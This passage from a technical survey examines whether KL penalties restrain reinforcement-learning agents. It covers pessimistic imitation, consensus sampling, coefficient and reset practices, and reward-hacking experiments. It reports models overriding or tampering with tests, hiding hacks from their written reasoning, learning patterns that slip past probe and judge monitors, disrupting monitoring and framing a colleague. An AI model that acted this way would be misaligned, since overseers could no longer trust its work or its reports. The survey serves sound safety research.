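The judge usually preferred the less optimized side and found it more complex. The interval widths match what 300 comparisons per cell would give. They reflect chance in the choice of transcripts but not differences between training runs, of which only three remained at each budget.

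Doubling the conversation length did not make empty replies less frequent. This agrees with the theorem, in which the limit on the divergence does not grow with trajectory length.

The experiment supports some steps in the argument behind Theorem 1 better than others. One step is that an imitator gives noticeable probability to things the people it imitates would never do. Cohen and colleagues reason that a policy within 10 nats of the base model can do something almost every time only if the base model does it at least once in about 22,000 attempts. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not search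 the data. Text from the web also contains broken transcripts and empty templates, so blank turns may be more common there than in real lessons.

The experiment best supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify a behavior that is unlikely under the reference model and then continue it with little further divergence. The results also fit the claim that staying close to an imitator still allows simple behaviors in particular, but the experiment did not compare silence with an equally rewarding behavior that was hard to describe. A further claim is that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximize reward. The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify this, and the silence result does not support it, because silence is simple whatever reward it earns. The conversation contained no clearly unprecedented event, so the experiment provides little evidence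 about new situations and none about overreach.

### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is to replace the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do." It uses a different imitator as the reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) originally developed this imitator, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, to act in a person's place and ask that person for help when unsure.

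This pessimistic imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps a top set of plausible ones. With a small number α, the hypothesis in position n belongs to the set if

w_n ≥ α · (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n).

For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it:

ν_α(a | h) = min ν(a | h), over all ν in the top set.

These minimums add up to less than 1 unless the hypotheses agree. The imitator hands the decision to a person with the remaining probability. The next table shows an example with three hypotheses about what people do when they need a locked file. All three are in the top set at an α of 0.05.

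| | Weight | Ask for access | Use the password | Hand over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 100% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 20% | 90% | 10% | – |
| Hypothesis C | 10% | 60% | 40% | – |
| Bayesian average | – | 94% | 6% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 60% | 0% | 40% |

If hypothesis A is true, people never use the password, but the Bayesian average still assigns a 6% probability to using it. An agent could make using it almost certain with a KL budget of 2.8 nats. With the pessimistic imitator as the reference, the agent cannot use the password at all under any finite budget.

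Cohen and colleagues prove the general result in a few lines. Let μ be the true trusted policy, and suppose it is in the top set. A minimum over the set can't exceed any member of it, so ν_α gives every action at most the probability that μ gives it, and the same holds for every sequence of actions. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so the log ratio of a trained policy π to ν_α is at least as large as its log ratio to μ. Averaging over what π does gives

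KL(π ‖ ν_α) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ).

Every policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within b nats of the people. This is the guarantee that was missing in the coin example. The guarantee depends on μ staying in the top set, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of μ.

The guarantee covers only the error that imitation introduces. If the demonstrators commit a forbidden act once in a million occasions, an agent with a 10-nat KL budget could still make it common, even if the reference policy were the demonstrators themselves rather than an imitation of them. Cohen and colleagues therefore promise protection only against things the demonstrators never attempt.

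### What the remedy requires

The pessimistic imitator, like Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed, and nobody has yet found a tractable way to approximate it faithfully, so the paper does not test it experimentally. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might replace the top set, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a convincing argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

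An agent regularized to this imitator must also be free not to act. In the example, the imitator assigns a total probability of only 60% to acting. Any policy that always acts is therefore at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, from the imitator at that step, and 100 such steps would exceed a budget of 50 nats. The developers could score unfinished tasks as zero to encourage the agent to act when it can, and have people available to handle the rest.

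Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. The expected sum of the cubes of its request probabilities, over an unlimited time, is at most

|A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator. A finite sum of cubes still allows an unlimited number of requests. If the probability of a request at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6, but the person would get about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and more after that.

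In a small simulation of a travel agency, the imitator chose restaurants in place of an employee who knew her three demanding clients. It had about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10^(−14). Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 1.5% of the steps, and no client left. The proven limit exceeds 10^44 with these settings, so it explains none of this success. The simulation also had a complete list of possible demonstrators, including the true one.

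The last condition, that the imitator's list of models includes the demonstrator's true policy, is the hardest to meet outside a simulation. The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* defends it by arguing that an imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models. But a bigger imitator doesn't necessarily have an accurate model of a person on its list, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the assumption is infeasible in many contexts. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it. Developers would also have to choose α without knowing the true policy's prior weight. If α is too large, the true policy may drop out of the top set, and if α is very small, the set contains so many hypotheses that the imitator seldom acts alone.

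Readers have mostly questioned the effect on performance. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't. Another replied that a developer who can extrapolate rewards to a new situation should be able to extrapolate normal behavior about as easily. The first commenter thought rewards extrapolate further, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps that led there.

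This is a fair objection for chess, where the rules prevent unacceptable ways of winning. But the search for a malaria cure can involve acceptable or unacceptable experiments, and a reward for the cure alone doesn't distinguish between them. Cohen and colleagues concede the loss of performance. They expect their method to allow somewhat better results than humans achieve, but not the best that a superhuman system could achieve.

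Another commenter in the same discussion compared the low-divergence exploits to adversarial images, which a classifier mislabels because of changes too small for people to notice. The commenter suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of the agent's behavior as well as to its tokens, because a strange plan made of ordinary sentences might look strange when summarized. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

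### Agreement among several models

The closest practical relative of the pessimistic imitator combines a few existing models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to

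(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

After a rejection, the algorithm tries again, and after R rejections it abstains. With s = 1 and a single round, it returns each output with the lowest probability that any model assigns to that output, and otherwise abstains. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to whole answers and a few models.

After R rounds, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, even if an adversary controls the others. More rounds make abstention rarer but loosen this limit. Kalai and colleagues consider three models, two of them safe, with an overlap of at least 0.2 between the safe ones. Overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of the two models' probabilities. In this case, the algorithm abstains with a probability of at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing an abstention rate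 below 1% takes 44 rounds, so the risk can be up to 44 times the safe models' average. This is tolerable if safe models almost never produce the unsafe output.

In a small test with 30 image prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each of its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The researchers present this as a check that the mechanism works. The third source was easy to catch because it gave its own picture a probability of 1 and all others zero. Also, 30 trials without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

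For agents, overlap is the main obstacle. Two safe language models may word the same answer so differently that their overlap shrinks exponentially with the answer's length, and the algorithm would then nearly always abstain. Overlap is much easier for a yes-or-no decision, so a developer could perhaps apply the method only where an agent is about to use a credential or delete a file, but Kalai and colleagues leave agents to future work. Their guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so risk can build up over a long trajectory.

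Agreement among models provides little protection against a fault they share. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while the same jailbreak often works on many of them. Overreach that is simple or common in training text is probably shared across models too. If every model assigns test tampering a probability of 5%, taking the lowest of these probabilities still leaves it at 5%.

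*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken consensus sampling. It proposes tracking the acceptance probabilities after failed rounds to identify models that appear unsafe for the task and exclude them from the decision. Kalai and colleagues proved a limit on the risk that allows for adversarial models, so as long as s models are safe, such an attack can raise the risk to that limit but not above it.

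*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar caution elsewhere in the system. It proposes estimating, while an agent runs, an upper limit on the probability that an action would violate a safety specification, and using this estimate to block dangerous actions. This approach needs a specification of harm, whereas the appeal of imitating people was that developers would not have to write down every limit.

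*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes training language models without a KL penalty, using a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic. The resulting policies drifted far from the reference policy but performed well when compared with human responses. This suggests that a KL penalty can exclude good policies along with bad ones. But the method corrects rewards that are too high for the result achieved. It might not lower the reward of the agent that used administrator rights to change a timestamp, because the new timestamp was the one the task required.

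## How the penalty is set, measured and reset in current training

Many developers have stopped applying a KL penalty, so it cannot restrain their agents. In recipes published in 2025 and 2026 for reasoning models and agents, some developers leave the penalty out, some set its coefficient, β, very low, and others update the reference policy during training.

### Coefficients and omissions

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a β of 0.001 for both R1-Zero, a reasoning model DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, and the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1. At that value, one unit of reward offsets 1,000 nats of drift. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common value for training on automatically checked answers. At 0.04, one unit of reward offsets 25 nats, enough to raise an act's probability from 1 in 72 billion under the reference policy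 to one half if nothing else earns the reward.

DeepSeek relied on other defenses against reward hacking. It scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules because it had found that models tend to exploit learned reward models during large-scale training. In R1's final stage it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer use could lead to hacking.

Developers of agents have often dropped the penalty. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses GRPO without its KL term. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes an open model for reasoning and coding, removes the term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement." *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, sets β to zero. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert says that Moonshot AI also dropped the penalty for its Kimi models. Lambert, who worked on Tmax,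 reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. By contrast, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty in long training runs for reasoning because it preserved stability and variety.

| Recipe | Trained for | Penalty toward a reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | Reasoning | β = 0.001, new reference every 400 steps |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Reasoning | Yes, with periodic resets |
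| *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* | Research agents | None |
| *GLM-5* | Reasoning stage | None |
| Kimi K2 to K3, according to Lambert | Agents | None |
| *Tmax* | Terminal agents | None (β = 0) |

These recipes are all open, so they are not evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use for their closed models. Lambert's observation that the penalty is disappearing from agent training is also based on open recipes.

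Lambert's main reason for the change is that automated checks are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. This is persuasive for math problems with known answers, but less so for agent tasks. The developers of the terminal agents used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for faults in 14,601 of their training tasks. It flagged 76% for checks too weak to show that the agent had finished the task, and another 11% for exposing the answer or the tests. Only 8% had no flagged faults. The developers then used GPT-5.6 Sol to repair most of the faulty tasks and discarded the rest. Training on the repaired set raised their 9-billion-parameter model's score on one benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%, probably because the model relied less on shortcuts.

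The percentages come from one model's judgments. Even after a repair, the new check may be unsound or may cover only the result and not the means.

### Estimating the divergence

Developers who apply the penalty can't compute it exactly, because the KL divergence between two policies is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible sequences of ten tokens. Training software therefore estimates the divergence from the responses the model produces.

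Two estimators are common. For each sampled token, let ρ be the reference policy's probability divided by the trained policy's. Then

K1 = −ln ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

In the earlier example, where training raised use of the password from 1% to 50%, K1 is 3.91 and K3 is 2.93 when the agent uses the password. When it asks, K1 is −0.68 and K3 is 0.30. Both estimators average 1.61 nats, the true divergence, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

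Both estimators use only responses the model has just generated. If an agent overreaches in one trajectory out of 10,000, a batch of 512 responses (the size DeepSeek used) has about a 5% chance of including one of those trajectories.

Developers can either subtract the KL estimate from the reward, so that drift has the same effect as a poor score, or add it to the loss, which the software differentiates to compute each update. GRPO popularized the second option.

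### A correct number with the wrong gradient

An estimator can give the right divergence on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces this to the two ways an update changes the divergence, through the log ratio for each response and through how often the model produces that response. An estimate in the loss accounts only for the first effect, and an estimate in the reward only for the second. With K1, the first effect averages to zero, so K1 gives the correct gradient in the reward and none in the loss.

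The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1, using the original model as the reference.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

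Using K1 in the loss is the clearest danger for someone relying on the penalty for safety. A configuration file might list a β of 0.1, and the logged divergence would be accurate, but the penalty's average gradient would be zero, so on average it would not restrain the policy at all. Consistent with this, the Qwen runs that stayed stable with this setting performed about as well as runs with no penalty. The researchers report that incorrect gradient estimators have spread to widely used public software.

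The problem with using the k3 estimator in the loss is harder to notice because training proceeds normally. GRPO usually uses k3 this way, as DeepSeek did. On average, its gradient at each token matches that of the reversed divergence, KL(reference ‖ trained), so it loses much of the advantage that the usual direction, KL(trained ‖ reference), has as a brake on rare acts.

A calculation for a single choice between a forbidden act and failure shows how much it loses. Let p be the reference policy's probability of the forbidden act and r the trained policy's. The correct penalty pushes down the log odds of the act with a strength of

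β · r(1 − r) · [ ln(r/(1 − r)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) ],

while K3 in the loss pushes with a strength of

β · (r − p).

The correct push has no upper limit as the act becomes rarer under the reference policy. The K3 push can never exceed β.

In the earlier impossible task, only a forbidden route with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000 earned the reward. At β = 0.2, the correct penalty limits the probability of taking that route to 13%, whereas with K3 in the loss it settles at 80%. If the reference probability were one in a trillion, the correct penalty would limit it to about 1 in 7 billion, but with K3 in the loss it would still settle at 80%, provided training ever tried the route. These figures assume exact gradients and an undivided reward of 1. The researchers measured accuracy and stability, not overreach, so nobody has confirmed this difference in a real agent.

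Fixing the gradient need not reduce performance. K1 in the reward gave better accuracy than K3 in the loss for both models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was higher by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss also makes the gradient correct. However, these gradients are exact only when the model trains on responses it has just produced. Agent training often runs asynchronously, so some responses come from older versions of the policy, and then none of the four arrangements in the table gives the exact gradient.

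In the asynchronous experiments, a penalty with β at only 0.005 stabilized training that was otherwise unstable, whether applied as K1 in the reward or as K3 in the loss. That is a reason to keep a penalty even apart from safety. Larger values of β lowered accuracy in the synchronous runs, so a developer who wants a strong brake still has to give up some performance.

### Limits on each update

Most recipes without a KL penalty still limit how far the policy can move in one update. Training software samples a batch of responses, then often takes several steps on it. For each token, it computes the ratio of the current probability to the probability under the policy that produced the batch. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a set range. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes PPO, the algorithm that made clipping common, with trust-region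 methods, which limit the divergence between successive policies. Penalties toward a baseline policy belong to a separate line of work.

A limit on each update doesn't cap the total drift. GLM-5's developers let the ratio of new to old probability rise to 1.28 before clipping. If each round of sampling and updating raised an act's probability by that factor, an act with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would reach 50% after 35 rounds. DeepSeek's setting for R1 allowed an elevenfold rise, so four rounds would be enough. The terminal-agent recipe runs for 500 steps, and R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400.

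The terminal-agent recipe instead limits the update by ignoring any token whose probability under the current policy differs by more than 0.1 from its probability when sampled. This approximates total variation distance. The limit is loose for rare acts, because a token's probability could rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10, a thousandfold increase, before reaching the threshold.

These limits address training instability rather than overreach. Lambert explains that agent trajectories now often run to more than 20 turns, that parts of them may come from older policies, and that the sampling and training software compute slightly different probabilities. The resulting mismatch can make training collapse. In the terminal-agent experiments, instability increased beyond ten turns and did not appear below five. Developers therefore worry more about drift from the policy that produced the data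 than about drift from the starting model.

The symbol β can mean different things in different training formulas. In the formula for GLM-5, β is 2 and bounds the mismatch between the sampling and training software, so it is not a KL coefficient. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a β of 0.04 does multiply a KL divergence, but in experiments that train from scratch, the divergence is from a recent snapshot of the policy itself. That term kept GRPO from collapsing when rewards were sparse, but it did not tie the policy to anything people had written.

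### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference policy eventually holds back learning. *Scaling Up RL* reports that in long runs the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so each update changes the policy less. The paper's remedy is a reference reset, which replaces the reference with a recent copy of the trained policy and drops the measured divergence to zero. DeepSeek reset the reference every 400 steps, which divided R1-Zero's training into 26 periods.

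Resetting the reference policy can improve results considerably. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a new method averaged 33% accuracy with a fixed reference and 47% with a reset every 160 updates. GRPO stayed near 42% either way. The 33% figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a weak penalty toward a fixed reference model can work badly. In a case the paper constructs, the starting model often gives the best response. Training first makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward rises, then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A stronger penalty would avoid this but keep the policy close to its starting point. Resetting the reference model frequently allows a strong penalty between resets and large changes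 over the whole run.

The same analysis shows what resets do to the brake. If training reaches the optimum in each period, the policy after t periods is proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(t · r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference policy. The result is the same as training once with a coefficient of β/t. On the impossible task at β = 0.2, one reset and a second period raise the forbidden route from 13% to 96%, the same figure as for a β of 0.1 without resets.

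Huang and colleagues also prove that, if each period ends close enough to its optimum, the policy stays at least half as likely as the original model to produce an optimal response on most tasks. An optimal response here is one that earns the highest reward, so the guarantee also applies to tampering with a test when tampering earns the highest reward.

Resets weaken a hard KL budget in the same way. Suppose the budget is 3 nats per period and the original reference policy commits some act once in 10,000 trajectories. By the two-outcome formula, the first period can raise the act's probability to about 40%. After a reset, the new reference policy already commits the act at that rate, so making it near-certain uses only ln(1/0.4), or about 0.9 nats, whereas it would require 9.2 nats from the original policy.

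The following table applies the same 3-nat budget to rarer acts.

| Original probability | Nats to near-certainty without resets | Highest after one period | After two periods | After three periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 40% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 27.6 | 12% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 1 in 10^100 | 230 | 1.3% | 81% | near 100% |

The budgets of successive periods therefore don't add up to a limit on total drift. A policy that moves 3 nats in each of two periods can end up 27.6 nats from where it began, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Resetting the reference after an act has become common also makes the penalty work against any later attempt to train the act away.

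Some recipes have a similar effect without an explicit reset. Huang and colleagues show that the squared-error method behind Kimi's 2025 models implicitly ties each new policy to the latest one. GLM-5's training ends with a stage that pulls the model toward the final checkpoints of earlier stages to recover lost skills. Some of those checkpoints have been through reinforcement learning, so this stage could also restore overreach learned there.

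Developers could keep a copy of the original model and continue to measure divergence from it after each reset, which would reveal total drift but not limit it. They could also test the current policy for overreach before making it the reference. Either step would take little compute compared with the training itself.

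## Training experiments that varied the penalty

The exponential-tilt formula implies that a KL penalty at the coefficients developers commonly use should do little to stop a model from adopting an exploit when nothing else earns the reward. In a few relevant experiments, research groups trained models in environments with a known loophole, in some cases at several values of β, and counted how often the models used it. Most of these experiments measure tampering with tests in coding tasks, which is only one kind of overreach.

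### Exploits that the prompt forbids

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published experiments with open models on competitive programming problems. A model's code could cheat on the tests by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, ending the test program early with a success signal, or adding a file that changes how the testing software reports results. The system prompt described these three exploits and told the model not to use them, so a model that used one was overreaching as well as hacking its reward. This makes the experiments more relevant to overreach than most.

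The researchers kept only problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, and formatting the reasoning correctly earned 1. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Each model learned to hack under most of these β values.

The main exception was a run in which the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned the exploits and then stopped using them. In several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero, and the model later learned to hack again, more firmly than before. A developer who tested such a model during the collapse would have found little hacking and might have attributed that to the penalty.

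Models learned to hack faster when the penalty coefficient β was lower. The researchers trained the larger Olmo model with β as high as 0.1 and varied how much detail the prompts gave about the exploits. Hacking emerged most consistently with low β and detailed descriptions in plain English. The sweep does not establish a value of β at which hacking stops.

The formula gives little reason to expect a stronger effect from these coefficients. If the software normalized rewards within each group, passing a test offset at least 100 nats of drift at β = 0.02. Even at β = 0.1, the reward would have offset 20 nats, enough to raise an act's probability from 1 in 485 million under the reference policy to about one half. The reference policy very probably gave these exploits a probability higher than 1 in 485 million, since the prompt explained them.

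Another set of runs shows why a lack of hacking is weak evidence that a penalty works. The researchers trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, then set β to 0 and left the exploits out of the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack in each of two runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with a prompt that described the exploits, all four models learned to hack. There was no penalty to restrain the GPT-OSS models in the earlier runs, so they probably failed to learn to hack because they seldom tried an exploit.

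The researchers also tested the trained models outside coding, including whether they would disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. The smaller Olmo model disrupted monitoring in 1% of cases after training at β = 0 and in 2% at β = 0.02. It framed a colleague in 18% of cases at both values. These behaviors are closer to general overreach than test tampering is, and neither was less common with the penalty. However, each figure comes from a single training run.

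### Hacks that the written reasoning leaves out

The models in these experiments write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of misconduct. METR used such text in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Monitoring works less well if a model reasons as though it were solving the problem honestly and then submits an exploit. In the March experiments, the smaller Olmo model hacked about as often with the penalty (β = 0.02) as without it (β = 0), but its reasoning mentioned the hack much less often with the penalty.

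In June 2026, UK AISI reported a follow-up with three random seeds for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and one for Qwen2.5-32B. The penalty again made mismatches between the reasoning and the answer more common. In Qwen, the rate rose from about 70% to nearly 100%. The rate rose in all four comparisons, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the penalty had no effect. The GPT-OSS models were harder to assess because they had learned to write two reasoning passages in a row and described the hack in only one.

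The researchers hypothesize that, because the exploits were simple, a model could use one without reasoning about it, so writing about the exploit earned no extra reward. The KL penalty still applied to the reasoning and pulled it toward the ordinary problem-solving text that the reference policy would write. In their account, the penalty also applied to the answer, but there the exploit earned enough reward to outweigh it.

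Two measurements support this account. The reasoning tokens had a much lower KL divergence in the run where the model hid its hacks than in one where the researchers rewarded reasoning that matched the answer. Applying the penalty only to the answer roughly halved the rate of mismatch. But Qwen's reasoning often failed to match its answers even without a penalty. The researchers suspect that earlier training on correct reasoning had given Qwen a habit of writing honest-looking solutions.

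The exponential-tilt formula does not predict this result by itself. If an openly planned hack and an unstated one earn the same reward, an ideal KL penalty keeps them in the same ratio as under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy plans an exploit in its reasoning once in 1,000 attempts and then uses it half the time. When its reasoning doesn't mention the exploit, it uses it once in 10,000 attempts. Open hacks are then about five times as common as unstated ones, and that ratio should hold after training. The penalty would favor unstated hacks only if the reference policy's rare hacks were mostly unstated, which the researchers did not report measuring.

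The way the penalty was applied may explain the difference. The KL term was in the loss, so the reasoning got no credit for making the exploit more likely under the reference policy later on. If the loss used the K3 estimator, the push against any one token also couldn't exceed β. A hack stated in the reasoning is then penalized there and again, more weakly, in the answer, while an unstated hack is penalized only in the answer. Putting the K1 estimator in the reward might therefore reduce concealment, but nobody seems to have tried this.

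At β = 0.02, the KL term contributed only about 2% to 3% of the total loss. This penalty was too weak to prevent hacking, but it apparently changed how the models reasoned about hacking. UK AISI therefore argues that developers who claim not to train on a model's reasoning should disclose any KL penalty they apply to that reasoning.

Subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning did not match the answer made the reasoning almost completely faithful. The researchers are unsure whether this is safe, because a model trained this way might learn to satisfy the judge that checks its reasoning. They also found that models that hacked openly had about three times the misalignment rate of those that hid their hacking. So the penalty might limit the spread of bad behavior to other situations while making the original hack harder to detect. The March results for the smaller Olmo model do not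 show this benefit, since its overall misalignment score was 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it.

Simple acts should be the easiest to conceal in this way. In the researchers' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini almost always found known exploits without written reasoning. Using a password from a log takes equally little planning. An agent that breaks into a system over hundreds of steps probably needs to write down some of its plan, and training would then reward that text.

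### A penalty of 0.001 and a simple loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, kept β fixed at 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems, about 20% of which it could initially solve. Each prompt named the function that would run the tests. If the model's answer defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real tests. The prompt didn't point out this loophole or forbid using it.

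In an early version of the experiment, with 200 training steps, the model found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. Attempts to override the tests rose from 0.09% of answers to about 93%, which requires a KL divergence of at least 6.3 nats. In 79% of answers, the model overrode the tests and failed the real ones. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still overrode the tests. The researchers later trained for 400 steps with ten seeds, and all ten runs ended in reward hacking.

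A KL divergence of 6.3 nats reduced the reward by at most about 0.01, while passing the tests added 3. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about what a strong penalty would do.

The correct answers that also overrode the tests are harder to explain with the formula. They earned the same reward as correct answers without an override, so overriding should have stayed rare on problems the model could solve, but it became almost universal. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a trick which works on every problem can spread through a model's shared parameters.

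The formula also suggests that a much larger β might have worked. The following figures assume an undivided reward of 3, a 0.09% chance of overriding the tests under the reference policy, and training that reaches the optimum.

| β | Honest success where the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time | Overriding the tests where it never succeeds honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | over 99% | nearly 100% |
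| 0.5 | 99% | 27% |
| 1 | 83% | 1.8% |

A β of 1 here is equivalent to about 0.33 with a pass/fail reward of 1, which is more than three times the largest value UK AISI tried. The run at 0.001 ended far from the optimum, so these figures are not forecasts. But they suggest that experiments on hacking have mostly skipped the range in which the penalty might restrain a model while still letting it learn.

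Easier problems also reduced hacking. When the initial success rate was 49% instead of 20%, the model hacked in six of ten unmonitored runs, compared with all ten on the harder set. A difference this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Hacking also began an average of 70 steps later on the easier problems, which is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues' rule also predicts less hacking on easier problems, because a trick has less of an advantage when honest work already succeeds often.

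### Penalties from a monitor

A monitor can lower the reward for a particular kind of act, whereas a KL penalty discourages all drift. Wong and colleagues compared several monitors, including a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a larger language model that judged whether an answer looked like reward hacking. When either flagged an answer, the software subtracted a fixed amount from the reward.

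Most runs with these basic monitors still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% worked as well as the real ones or better, even though the real monitors were at least as accurate before training. The model could not learn to exploit the simulated monitors' errors because they were random. The real monitors' errors followed recognizable patterns, and training reinforced the answers that escaped detection. For example, hacked answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge.

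The size of the penalty mattered as well. With a monitor that was 90% accurate and made its errors at random, and a deduction of 3, a hack earned an average of 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. But an honest failure usually earned only 0.5, so hacking still earned more on problems the model couldn't solve. In the early version, the researchers calculated that a deduction of 4 would reduce the average reward for hacking to −0.1. Larger deductions also penalize honest answers more when the monitor wrongly flags them. With a deduction of 6 that varied with the probe's or judge's score, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that were no longer attempts to solve the problem.

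Removing flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them did not reliably prevent reward hacking either. Even with perfect labels, the model hacked in four of ten runs. The labels did not cover correct answers that also overrode tests, so training kept rewarding the model for overriding the tests.

Better monitors helped. A probe trained on examples of this hack prevented it in all runs, although new training seeds still produced internal changes that helped the model evade the probe. More capable judges also held up better during training. The researchers applied these lessons to a medical task, where the model flattered patients by agreeing with wrong diagnoses, and to biographies, where it invented facts. With a better judge and other changes, flattery fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and the rate of hacking in biographies fell by 86 percentage points.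 Neither behavior involves exceeding a permission, so these tasks do not show how well monitors prevent overreach.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier paper on the coding and medical tasks, reported that its best methods matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude more cautiously that no method they tried completely prevented hacking without reducing performance.

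On the coding task, the KL penalty would need a β of about 0.4 to reduce the reward for an override by 3, the monitor's usual deduction. At that strength, it would also discourage every useful change that was equally unlikely under the reference policy. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on detecting the hack, so it can't fail because a reassuring explanation disguised the hack.

### Scores from a language-model judge

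No program can check the answer for tasks such as giving advice or writing stories, so developers may use another language model's judgment as the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with a design like that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Liu and Yu's team treated the scores of GPT-OSS-120B as the true reward, trained smaller models to imitate its judgments, and used those smaller judges to train other models.

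Models hacked the reward when they were trained with judges that gave a score without reasoning first. Scores from the smaller judge rose almost to the maximum, but those from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. To try to prevent this, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and with no penalty for comparison. Reward hacking followed a similar course at every weight. The researchers note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier result. The sweep used only one judge and one starting model, and it concerned the quality of answers, not permissions.

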